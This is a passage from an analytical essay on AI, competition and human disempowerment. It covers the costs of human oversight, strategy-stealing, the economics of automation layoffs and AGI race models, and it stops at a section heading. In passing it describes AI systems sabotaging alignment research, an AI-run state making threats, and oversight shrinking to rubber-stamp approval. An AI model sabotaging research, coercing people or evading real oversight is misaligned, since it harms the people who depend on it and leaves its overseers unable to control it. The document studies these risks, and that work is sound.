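The growth advantage of firms without oversight depends on what oversight costs, how much revenue firms earn from their capital, and how much of their profit they reinvest. A firm that reinvests all its profit and whose yearly revenue equals its capital grows by 10% a year if its costs are 90 for every 100 of revenue. If oversight costs another 2, it grows by 8%, two points less than a rival without oversight. A power company whose yearly revenue is a fifth of its capital would fall behind by only 0.4 points if oversight also cost it 2 for every 100 of revenue. Both gaps would be half as large if the firms and their rivals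 paid out half their profits.

An institution can also survive while its share shrinks. The firm in the example still grows by 8% a year, and Alchian's condition for survival is a positive profit, not the highest possible one. But the firm may not survive if rivals use their lower costs to cut prices. If the price of what used to sell for 100 falls to 91, the rival with costs of 90 still makes 1, while the firm with costs of 92 loses 1 and must eventually close or change. Even a small oversight cost can therefore put a firm out of business when price competition is fierce.

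Selection can also favour an arrangement that will ruin everyone who adopts it. Suppose all the ceding firms rely on the same AI system, which has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a failure that bankrupts them all. With an advantage of 20 points, they reach half the market in 23 years, and there is a 79% chance that the failure has not happened by then. Alchian noted that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to risk-takers who get lucky rather than to careful people who gather the facts.

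All this applies best to firms in competitive markets. A ministry doesn't need profits to survive, and no rival ministry can take its customers. States do sometimes disappear through conquest or collapse, but too rarely for small differences in efficiency to decide which ones remain. If public institutions cede control, it is more likely because they chose to, perhaps under pressure from firms or other states, than because competition removed the ones that kept people in charge.

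### What keeping people in charge costs

Keeping a person in charge can make decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is what many institutions mean by keeping someone in charge.

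The loss was 0.27 standard deviations in tasks where people chose among fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination gained 0.19. That gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it differed reliably from the loss in the choice tasks.

It mattered more who was better at the task to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

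| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it. If so, giving people the final say improves decisions until AI overtakes them at the task, and leads to worse decisions afterwards. Institutions that cede control to AI would then have a growth advantage that starts near zero and widens. If it widened by one percentage point every year, these institutions would go from 1% to half of the total in about 30 years.

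Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had also tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, although the analysis can't show that the division caused the improvement. An institution may therefore be able to cut its oversight cost by giving people the parts of a job they do best, instead of a veto over everything.

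People also seem to be bad at catching the AI's mistakes, which oversight is supposed to do. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items. An institution that always knew whom to believe could have been 8.9 percentage points more accurate than AI alone, but simply combining the two sets of judgements gained only 0.4 points. The institution would have had to pay for people's time while getting almost none of the possible benefit.

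Slowness may become the largest disadvantage of keeping people in charge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, produce actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Users who must approve one step after another stop reviewing them carefully. If a person needs six minutes to check work that would have taken her an hour to do, she can approve at most ten hours' worth of work in an hour, however fast the AI becomes. An institution that has her check only one item in ten can get through a hundred hours' worth in the same time, and one that checks nothing has no such limit.

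These experiments didn't measure profit or growth, so we can't tell from them which row of the growth table applies. They do suggest that the oversight cost is rising in tasks where AI has overtaken people. This is in addition to the rising cost of keeping reviewers alert, which Bastani and Cachon identified.

### Law, liability and customers

A law can remove the growth advantage by imposing the same cost on every competitor. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and override their output. If every bank in a market complied equally, none would gain by dismissing its loan officers. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks include little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. A bank that pays one tired reviewer to click "approve" may satisfy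 an inspector for a fraction of what real review costs. Selection would then favour the cheapest oversight that passes inspection, leaving people with only formal authority.

Liability makes uncaught errors more expensive. In Yin and colleagues' model, oversight cost ten times what it was worth at an error rate of 1 in 100. If courts raised the cost of an uncaught error from 1,000 to 10,000, the oversight would pay for itself. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that cost would have to reach 1,000,000, a hundred times more for a system ten times as reliable. Planted errors keep the worker alert for 0.25 per task, so with them an error cost of 500 would be enough. Liability therefore protects oversight much better where institutions have a cheap way to provide it.

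Customers can also pay for human judgement directly. If a fifth of borrowers will pay enough extra to cover the cost of loan officers, banks that employ loan officers can hold about a fifth of the market, however fast their rivals grow. This protection lasts only as long as those borrowers can afford the extra charge. A family choosing a mortgage may keep paying it, but a company may not if its own competitors borrow more cheaply.

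### The strategy-stealing assumption

The calculations so far assume that keeping people in charge slows an institution down. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to think that people could keep their influence without this slowdown. Suppose unaligned AI, which pursues aims people don't share, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. The assumption is that whatever strategy the unaligned AI uses to gain influence, a group of people with 1% of the resources could use an equivalent one, with help from AI that shares their aims. Ninety-nine such groups would each do as well as the unaligned AI, so people would keep about 99% of the influence, and r in the growth formula would be zero.

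An institution that followed this advice would let its AI make everyday decisions at full speed. Its people would keep what Christiano calls flexible influence, the ability to decide later what to do with the gains. They would have ceded control but would not be disempowered, provided the AI acted on their later decision. If the assumption is true, it doesn't save the loan officers' jobs, but it does weaken the claim that competition must take away people's influence over the outcome.

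Christiano treats this as an assumption, and lists eleven ways it could fail. It depends on several conditions:

- Aligned AI has to be as effective as unaligned AI. If making a system trustworthy also makes it slower or less capable, the careful group falls behind.
- People's aims must be as easy to pursue as their rivals' aims. It is easier to train an AI system, or run an institution, to raise quarterly profit than to serve the long-term interests of a town, because anyone can check the profit.
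- One side's loss has to be the other side's gain. Otherwise threats can pay, and cautious people can't copy them.
- People can't have costly needs that their rivals lack. People have to stay alive, and they want to take part in the world without falling victim to manipulation.
- They have to actually use the strategy. Some will give resources to an AI system that seemed a good idea at the time, or won't care about the long term.

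An example illustrates the condition about threats. Two states each hold 50 units of a resource, and a war would leave each with 30. State A cares about how much it has, so it would give up almost 20 units to avoid the war. An AI system controls State B and cares only about its share of the total. That share is one half with or without the war, so the system loses nothing by carrying out a threat to attack. State A can't credibly make the same threat, because everyone knows it would lose 20 units in the war.

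Needs can be costly even in peaceful competition. If people spend 2% of their wealth each year on living well while AI systems with the same returns reinvest everything, r is 0.02 again. People who began with 99% of all wealth would own only half after 230 years. They would hardly notice the loss in any one year, and might think living well was worth it. They could also tax the AI systems' wealth, as long as they still controlled the government.

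### Does the thesis reduce to misalignment or concentration?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes responding to Kulveit and colleagues, makes a related argument. If AI is aligned, then even when nobody earns wages, capital income still goes to its owners, and AI can invest it for them. Most people might own very little, but the owners of capital and the heads of governments would stay in power. Everyone would lose power only if AI stopped serving these people too. The post therefore argues that convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. Its author guesses that all humans losing power with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

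Another question in the post is why a few dozen leaders would compete so hard that they all lost control, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. These leaders would probably be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where stable cooperation is possible. Having so few competitors also weakens the selection argument, because selection needs many competitors that differ and can replace one another. With three companies and two states, the outcome depends mostly on what their leaders choose.

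Several defenders of the thesis, including some who had worked on the original paper, responded beneath the post. One reply was that the answer depends on what "aligned" means, because AI could do what its developers want and approve of and gradual disempowerment could still follow. Another was that AI systems will serve institutions, not the people nominally in charge of them. For example, British kings once had a large say in how to raise and spend revenue. The tax authority still collects it in the king's name, but he now has almost no say. A commenter objected that English kings lost their powers through rebellion and execution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss.

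If a bank's AI pursues the bank's growth, it is aligned with the bank, and the bank can copy any strategy its rivals use. The directors may still lose the ability to steer the bank. The post's author asks why they wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. Selection is a partial answer. If pursuing the directors' wishes slows a bank's growth, banks whose directors insist on them will fall behind banks whose directors don't. How far they fall behind again depends on r.

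Another reply is that a ruler might knowingly accept a deal that brings a century of wealth and power and then leaves everything to AI. Each such deal would put pressure on others to do the same. A further reply is that competition could stop institutions from using existing aligned AI if it performs worse than the alternative, a difference AI researchers call the *alignment tax*.

The post makes the best case it can for the thesis by imagining a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. In this scenario, no country can verify that another's AI will keep its promises. Verification would require an AI inspector with access to all the training data and code, and the inspected country would fear that the inspector would pass on its secrets. The author found this case more convincing than expected, but still less worrying than AI that seeks power or people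 who use AI to seize power.

The author remains unsure whether partial alignment can last. Institutions could set millions of AIs to work on alignment research, and the AIs would either make quick progress or sabotage the work, which would be the familiar AI takeover scenario. Under the growth formula, with an alignment tax of five percentage points a year, institutions that use unaligned AI would go from 1% to half of the total in 92 years, but they would still have less than 2% if researchers removed the tax after ten years. However, the author acknowledges that alignment may get harder as AI systems grow more intelligent and take on more complex work, in which case the tax would remain and the share of these institutions would keep rising.

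## Can firms automate against their own collective interest?

When rivals automate and cut their prices, a firm that keeps its staff can lose customers. Automation can also shrink the whole market, because workers who lose their wages buy less. A supermarket chain that replaces its cashiers saves all their wages but loses only what they used to spend in its own shops, while other businesses lose the rest of the cashiers' spending.

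In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this externality and conclude that firms can automate so much that their own profits fall, even if every manager foresees this. The algebra is short, and we can also use it to find when the trap disappears.

### Why firms automate too much

Suppose N identical firms sell the same product, share the market equally, and have the same number of tasks. A person can do a task for the wage w, or an AI system can do it at a cost of c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Firm i chooses the share αᵢ of its tasks to automate. Integrating AI gets harder as a firm automates more, so the firm also pays kαᵢ²/2 per task, where k measures this friction.

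Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's product. People who lose their jobs replace a share η of the lost wages, for example through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N, because all N firms share the lost sales. Compared with a world in which nobody automates, firm i's profit per task changes by

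sαᵢ − kαᵢ²/2 − (ℓ/N) × (the sum of all firms' automation rates).

If the firm raises its own rate slightly, it gains s − ℓ/N − kαᵢ for each unit of the increase. It does best to go on until this gain reaches zero, at

**equilibrium rate = (s − ℓ/N)/k.**

The other firms' rates don't appear in this formula, so the same rate is best whatever the others do, and it is a dominant strategy. If all the firms could bind themselves to one common rate α, each would gain sα − kα²/2 − ℓα, which is highest at

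**cooperative rate = (s − ℓ)/k.**

The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. No rate can go below 0 or above 1, so a firm whose formula gives more than 1 automates everything. The cooperative rate is based only on profits, and would be lower if the firms also cared about their workers' incomes.

Let w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, k = 1 and N = 7. Automating a task saves a firm 0.7 and reduces the sector's sales by 0.35, but the firm itself loses only 0.05 of those sales. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if each automated 35%.

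At the cooperative rate, each firm gains 0.061 per task compared with no automation. At the equilibrium rate it gains 0.016, so firms are still slightly better off than before AI but lose almost three quarters of the possible gain. If one firm alone went back to 35%, it would lose 0.045 and its six rivals would together gain 0.09. Workers' income, including the income they replace, falls to 76% of its original level at the cooperative rate and 55% at the equilibrium rate.

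More competitors widen the gap, because each firm then bears a smaller part of the demand it destroys:

| Number of firms | Equilibrium rate | Cooperative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

A monopolist automates at the cooperative rate because it bears the whole loss itself. The incentive to automate beyond that rate gets stronger as the number of firms grows, so this mechanism could affect thousands of small firms as well as a few large ones. In Fershtman and Judd's model of delegation, by contrast, the incentive to hire an aggressive manager faded as the number of firms grew.

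AI that produces more than a worker does widens the gap further, because a firm that automates more than its rivals also sells more and gains market share. Suppose the seven firms pay total wages of 7, and spending from sources other than their workers is 10. If an AI system produces 10% more per task than a person, the equilibrium rate rises from 0.65 to about 0.78. The cooperative rate stays at 0.35, because the firms can't all gain market share at once. Falk and Tsoukalas point out that customers get more goods for their money in this case, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that society is worse off.

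### Cheap AI ends the dilemma

Without friction (k = 0), the model can become a pure prisoner's dilemma. Every additional task then brings the same gain, so a firm automates everything or nothing. Suppose there are two firms and AI costs 0.8 per task, with the other values unchanged. Automating a task now saves s = 0.2, while the sector still loses 0.35 in sales, of which each firm bears 0.175. The table gives the change in profit per task compared with no automation, with firm A's listed first.

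| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −0.175, 0.025 |
| **A automates** | 0.025, −0.175 | −0.15, −0.15 |

Automating adds 0.025 to a firm's own profit whatever its rival does, so both automate and each loses 0.15.

But this holds only when AI costs between 0.65 and 0.825. Above that range, a firm that automates saves less than its own share of the lost sales, so neither does. Below it, the saving s is larger than the whole demand loss ℓ, so automating is still dominant, but both firms gain when both do it. At a cost of 0.3, for example, each gains 0.35. With very many firms, the upper limit rises toward the wage of 1, but the lower limit stays at 0.65.

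The dilemma therefore ends, at least for owners, once AI is cheap enough. With friction, the gap between the equilibrium and cooperative rates can persist at a lower cost of AI, as it did in the seven-firm example. As AI becomes easier to integrate, the gap first widens and then closes. If k fell from 1 to 0.65 in that example, firms would automate everything, and the gap would grow from 0.30 to about 0.46. At k = 0.35, the cooperative rate would also reach 1 and the gap would close. All the workers would have lost their jobs, so Falk and Tsoukalas warn against reading a gap of zero as harmless. However, the harm would then fall on people who don't make the choice, and the firms would no longer be automating against their collective interest.

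The externality can also be positive. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, η would be above 1, and each automated task would increase the sector's sales. Firms would then automate too little, since most of the extra sales would go to their rivals. Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below 1, because past waves of displacement left workers with large, lasting earnings losses.

### Taxing automation

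In this model, a policy can change how much firms automate only by changing what they gain or lose from one more automated task. A *universal basic income*, an equal payment to everyone, fails because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales however much the firm automates. A tax on profits also fails, because the automation rate that earns a firm the most profit before a tax of, say, 25% also earns it the most after.

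A tax on each automated task does work. If the government sets it at ℓ(1 − 1/N), the harm a firm does to its rivals, the firm's own best automation rate becomes the cooperative one. Economists call this a *Pigouvian tax*. In the seven-firm example, the tax is 0.30 per task.

| Policy in the seven-firm example | Equilibrium rate | Cooperative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Basic income or profit tax | 0.65 | 0.35 |
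| Workers receive half of all profits | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Retraining raises η from 0.3 to 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Six of the seven firms coordinate | 0.40 for the six, 0.65 for the seventh | 0.35 |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Profit-sharing barely helps, because workers spend only part of the money in the sector and most of that goes to rival firms. Retraining halves the gap. Firms then automate slightly more than before, but this is less of a problem for them because each automated task destroys less demand.

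Voluntary coordination fails because a firm gains more by staying out. When six firms limit their automation, each gains 0.048 per task, while the seventh gains 0.091, more than the 0.061 it would gain by joining. Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't observe how much their rivals have automated, so they could hardly enforce an agreement. A tax authority, by contrast, can demand payroll and purchasing records.

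Whether firms would welcome the tax depends on what the government does with the revenue. At a rate of 35%, each firm pays 0.105 in tax per task, more than the 0.061 it gains from AI. Firms are worse off than with no tax if the government keeps the money, but better off if it pays the money back in equal sums, regardless of how much each firm has automated.

Falk and Tsoukalas find it more natural to spend the tax revenue on displaced workers. But even if the government gave all of it to households as a flat payment, and households spent half of it in the sector, each firm would gain less than 0.01, compared with 0.016 without the tax. Owners in the trap could therefore oppose the version of the tax that compensates the people they laid off.

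The ranking of policies reverses once AI is so cheap that automating everything maximises the firms' joint profit. There is then no excess automation for the tax to correct. The only remaining problem is who gets the money, so Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income paid for by a profit tax.

### Does the lost spending come back?

An obvious objection to the model is that when a firm stops paying money in wages, its owners receive that money as profit and can spend it. If they save it instead, someone else can borrow and spend it. In a *general equilibrium* analysis, which follows money through all markets at once, one sector's lost sales might become another sector's gain.

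Falk and Tsoukalas reply that wealthy owners spend less of an additional dollar than workers do, and spend it on different things. A supermarket chain can't quickly switch to making yachts. In the two-firm dilemma, owners would have to spend, within the same sector, 1.75 times what they save on each task to make up for the lost sales.

The reply is less convincing about saving. If owners save more, interest rates should fall until other people borrow and spend the extra savings. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in an economy without frictions this would restore total demand and leave no case for a corrective tax. They argue that the loss is real when interest rates are already near zero and can't fall far enough, or when displaced workers can't borrow against their future income.

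Several claims are weaker in the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, than in the first, from March. The general-equilibrium result in the fourth version depends on adjustment frictions, the costs and delays that keep an economy from rearranging itself after a shock. The trap is therefore a much more conditional prediction than the single-sector algebra suggests. The paper's title describes what may happen in an economy that adjusts slowly and has weak demand, and firms in other economies could make the same choices without harming one another.

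Other economists also expect much of the lost demand to return. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, estimates that other sources of demand offset most of the drop in spending by exposed American workers, although concentrated share ownership limits spending from AI income. Imas (2026), in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, thinks automation could hold growth down but calls the assumptions needed to make the economy shrink "likely too extreme". Imas would rather give people a stake in capital, through something like Alaska's Permanent Fund, than tax AI companies, because a tax could discourage investment.

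Another argument for slowing automation doesn't require firms to harm one another's sales. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, model displaced workers who need time to move to new jobs and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms ignore this when they automate. A government that can't fully relieve the workers' borrowing problem then does best to tax automation, even if it has no wish to redistribute income. The workers bear the harm in this model, so it supports a tax but doesn't show that firms automate against their own collective interest.

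Falk and Tsoukalas's model predicts that profits fall while layoffs rise, especially in industries with many competing firms, whereas ordinary models of cost-cutting technology predict higher profits. Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the scale needed to test this prediction.

Layoffs themselves are easier to find. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) collects figures from several sources, including the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which attributes 116,175 job cuts between January and August 2026 to AI, 22% of the total. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with other occupations. In the euro area, the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment mainly to the business cycle. Even if AI caused all of these losses, they would show only that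 firms are replacing people, which firms would also do if they all gained from it.

### A slump that a central bank might prevent

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a Pompeu Fabra University working paper, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) study the same link between wages and demand in a whole economy. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while capitalists, roughly the richest tenth of the population, save a larger share of their income as they get richer. AI increases J, the share of tasks that capital can do, which is also capital's share of national income.

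Suppose J rises from 0.40 to 0.43 and the economy could now produce 10% more. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, J multiplied by output stays constant in the model, so output falls to 0.40/0.43 of its old level, a drop of 7%. Workers receive a smaller share of a smaller total, so their income falls by almost 12%. The capitalists' consumption doesn't change.

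Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity". Replacing workers with capital cuts each firm's costs, but when many firms do so, sales can fall even at the firms that automated. They describe this as a coordination failure, but in game-theoretic terms it is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because they assume capital is always the cheaper way to do any task firms can automate. No firm would therefore go back to workers, even if it expected the others to.

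The same automation leads to a boom if the central bank keeps everyone employed. Output eventually rises by 10%, and although workers' share of it falls from 60% to 57%, their total income rises by about 4.5%. So whether firms automate against their collective interest depends partly on what the central bank does.

The central bank may find this difficult. Real wages have to fall at first to keep people employed, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise. Later, workers' weak spending lowers the interest rate that full employment requires. If that rate falls below zero, the central bank can't cut its own rate far enough, and the slump returns. This is one of the two conditions under which Falk and Tsoukalas consider their externality real.

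Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies, or lower taxes on employment, in addition to monetary policy. These make workers cheaper to hire, which holds down prices, and give workers more to spend. The subsidies they model are too small to change which tasks firms automate. An automation tax would reduce automation, whereas these subsidies limit its damage to demand and let firms keep the more productive technology. The subsidies therefore look better if that damage is the only concern, but they don't help much if people have other reasons to want humans to keep doing the work.

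### When automation outlasts its cause

The same link between wages and sales can also produce a coordination game. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each firm can keep its full team to work with the AI or let AI take over part of the team's work. A full team delivers a better service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. But the firm has to pay the team's salaries even when business is slow.

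Suppose a full team costs 40, and a firm that automates dismisses half of it. After paying an AI supplier outside the region, a firm with a full team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales and an automated firm keeps 60. Clients from elsewhere spend 85 at each firm, workers spend half of their wages on local services, and the firms' owners live outside the region. If every firm keeps its team, each sells 85 + 20 = 105. If all automate, each sells 95. One firm's profits are then:

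| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its team** | 44 | 36 |
| **Automates** | 43 | 37 |

Each firm does best by matching the others. All prefer the outcome in which they all keep their teams, but the only firm to rebuild its team in an automated region would lose 1.

A temporary shock can therefore have a lasting effect. If outside clients' spending drops from 85 to 70, automating becomes the better choice for a firm even when the others keep their teams, so they all automate. When outside spending returns to 85, each firm is in the right-hand column of the table, and none has a reason to rebuild its team. Banerjee and Wang show that expectations also matter, because firms reorganise at different times. From the same starting point, firms may rebuild if they expect the local market to grow and automate if they expect it to shrink.

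A temporary policy can reverse this. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay those that keep their teams, so no public money is needed. In the example, a firm would rebuild its team for a payment slightly above 1, ignoring hiring and training costs. Once more than half of the firms have full teams, rebuilding is profitable without the payment. Falk and Tsoukalas's tax, by contrast, has to stay in place as long as the externality does, because their firms would go back to automating as soon as the tax ended.

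The coordination game depends on a human team earning more from each dollar of sales than AI does alone. If AI improves so that an automated firm keeps 65 cents instead of 60, it earns 48 when the others keep their teams and 42 when they don't. Automating is now dominant, but when every firm automates, each earns 42 instead of the 44 it would earn if they all kept their teams, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 cents, each firm earns 46.5 when they all automate, and their owners prefer that result. As AI improves, the firms first lose the ability to recover by agreement, and then their owners stop wanting to. A temporary scheme to restore human teams would therefore have to come before automating becomes dominant.

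### From lost income to lost control

Firms in Falk and Tsoukalas's model choose rationally, and under the right conditions they end up worse off by their own standards, so the model can pass the first two of the four tests. It fails the persistence test because it has only one period and nothing in its equations makes a task harder to give back to a person. If AI became more expensive than workers, every firm in the model would rehire immediately. Falk and Tsoukalas note that much investment in AI is hard to reverse, but their model leaves this out. Banerjee and Wang show how automation can persist, at least while AI is good enough to replace teams but not so good that firms would prefer to operate without them.

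Neither model addresses control. The rate α measures how many tasks are automated, whether or not they involve decisions. A company could automate 65% of its tasks, all clerical, and leave its managers in charge, while another could lose control of its business by automating only 5%, if that 5% includes deciding whom to hire, what to charge and where to invest. The owners in the model always choose α, and the automation tax works only because they can still change it when their incentives change.

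Lost income can reduce people's influence indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because customers can take their money elsewhere. In the seven-firm example, with other spending of 10, automation cuts workers' share of the sector's sales from 26% to 16%, so firms would have less reason to consider what workers want when deciding what to make. But the other spending may also come from people, including the firms' owners. In that case, influence has moved from poorer customers to richer ones rather than from people to machines.

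## Why would AI developers race if they expect to lose by it?

The firms in Falk and Tsoukalas's model harm one another, but each still gains from its own automation. Developers of the most advanced AI may harm themselves as well. Several of their leaders have warned that the technology could be disastrous for everyone, yet they are spending billions of dollars to build it sooner. Theorists model this as a race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. The first to reach it wins a large prize, but a disaster hurts every competitor, whoever causes it.

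Losing control of AI is one form this disaster could take. Most race models treat the disaster as an accident that becomes more likely when developers hurry. One way to hurry is to hand over control early, for example by letting AI systems run experiments that people used to check. The models assume that the damage is permanent, so they can explain why developers would risk losing control but not why they would not regain it.

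### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early version of the model. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

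Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss are equal at

**s = µ/(en),**

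or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each takes half the possible precautions. The probability of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, when it would have been 0.5 if both had been completely safe. This is a trap. With five teams, the probability of disaster rises to 80%.

Knowing more can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows its own capability cuts safety if it is weak. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger depends on the best team's lead over the second, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. This is worth doing only if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the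 leader takes only a tenth of the possible precautions.

The table gives the probability of disaster when µ = 2.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher µ, which makes skill matter more and recklessness less. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too. But if teams know only their own capability and µ is 4, the risk at e = 0.5 is slightly lower with five teams than with two, because the most capable of five teams is seldom weak. Armstrong and colleagues warn that keeping capabilities secret, which looks safer in the table, can make it harder to build trust.

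In this model, somebody always builds the AI. The teams can regret their lack of caution, but we can't use the model to tell whether they would have preferred no AI at all.

### When reaching the goal is worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms below a critical market size and a negative one above it, but they race even when the value is negative.

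A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a firm gains 10 if it reaches AGI first and safely, that every firm loses 20 if AGI causes doom, and that a firm gets 0 if a rival succeeds safely or nobody builds AGI. If the probability of doom is 40%, reaching AGI first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival gets there first with the same risk, the firm gets −8, because it has no chance of gaining the 10. Winning is therefore 6 better than losing, and a firm that quits gets −8 rather than 0 if a rival goes on to build AGI.

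To see how the number of firms affects the race, suppose a firm that spends a share a of its resources on speed causes doom with probability a if it wins. Suppose also that its chance of winning is proportional to a², so a small lead in speed makes a big difference, and that the length of the race doesn't matter. With N firms, each spends a share a = 2(N − 1)/(5N − 2) in equilibrium.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and probability of doom | Value of reaching AGI first | Value if a rival does |
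|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 2.5 | −5 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 | −6.7 |
| 10 | 37.5% | −1.25 | −7.5 |

The critical number here is four firms. With ten, each expects −6.9 from the race as a whole but would get −7.5 if it alone spent nothing on speed, so it races to lose less. Firms can also regret the race when there are fewer than four of them. With only two, each expects −1.25, while a completely safe race would have given each 5.

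Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work. She says firms will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they are in the market, "so they may as well participate and hope" to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such a firm has a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company can therefore issue public warnings while racing without being hypocritical, even if its motives are selfish.

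*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that as the catastrophic risk increases, firms deploy despite a negative expected value under a wider range of conditions. It calls these conditions the "suicide region". The example above is similar. If each firm loses 40 from doom instead of 20, ten firms become more careful and spend 26% on speed instead of 37.5%, but reaching AGI now has a negative value with as few as three firms. The extra caution doesn't make up for the greater damage.

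Several policies could help, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, though each only in some environments:

- **Mergers** reduce the pressure for speed. In the example, going from ten firms to two lowers the probability of doom from 37.5% to 25%. The price is that fewer people then control the technology.
- **Limits on resources**, such as computing power, always delay AGI, but their effect on the risk changes sign at the critical market size. When there are few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can afford safety as well as speed.
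- **Commitment** by one firm can slow the others. Suppose one of the two firms in the example could bind itself to spend only 15% on speed. Its rival's best response would be to go down from 25% to 19%. The probability of doom would fall to 17%, and both firms would be better off. As with Schelling's bet, this works only if the firm can't change its mind later.
- **A cautious public project** could offer a safer way to AGI and lead private firms to take more care.

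*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds well-designed private liability to the list. It also finds that verifying what rivals are doing slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

Competition can speed up or delay the deployment of AI. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that first-mover advantages can make firms deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

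### How a race could stop

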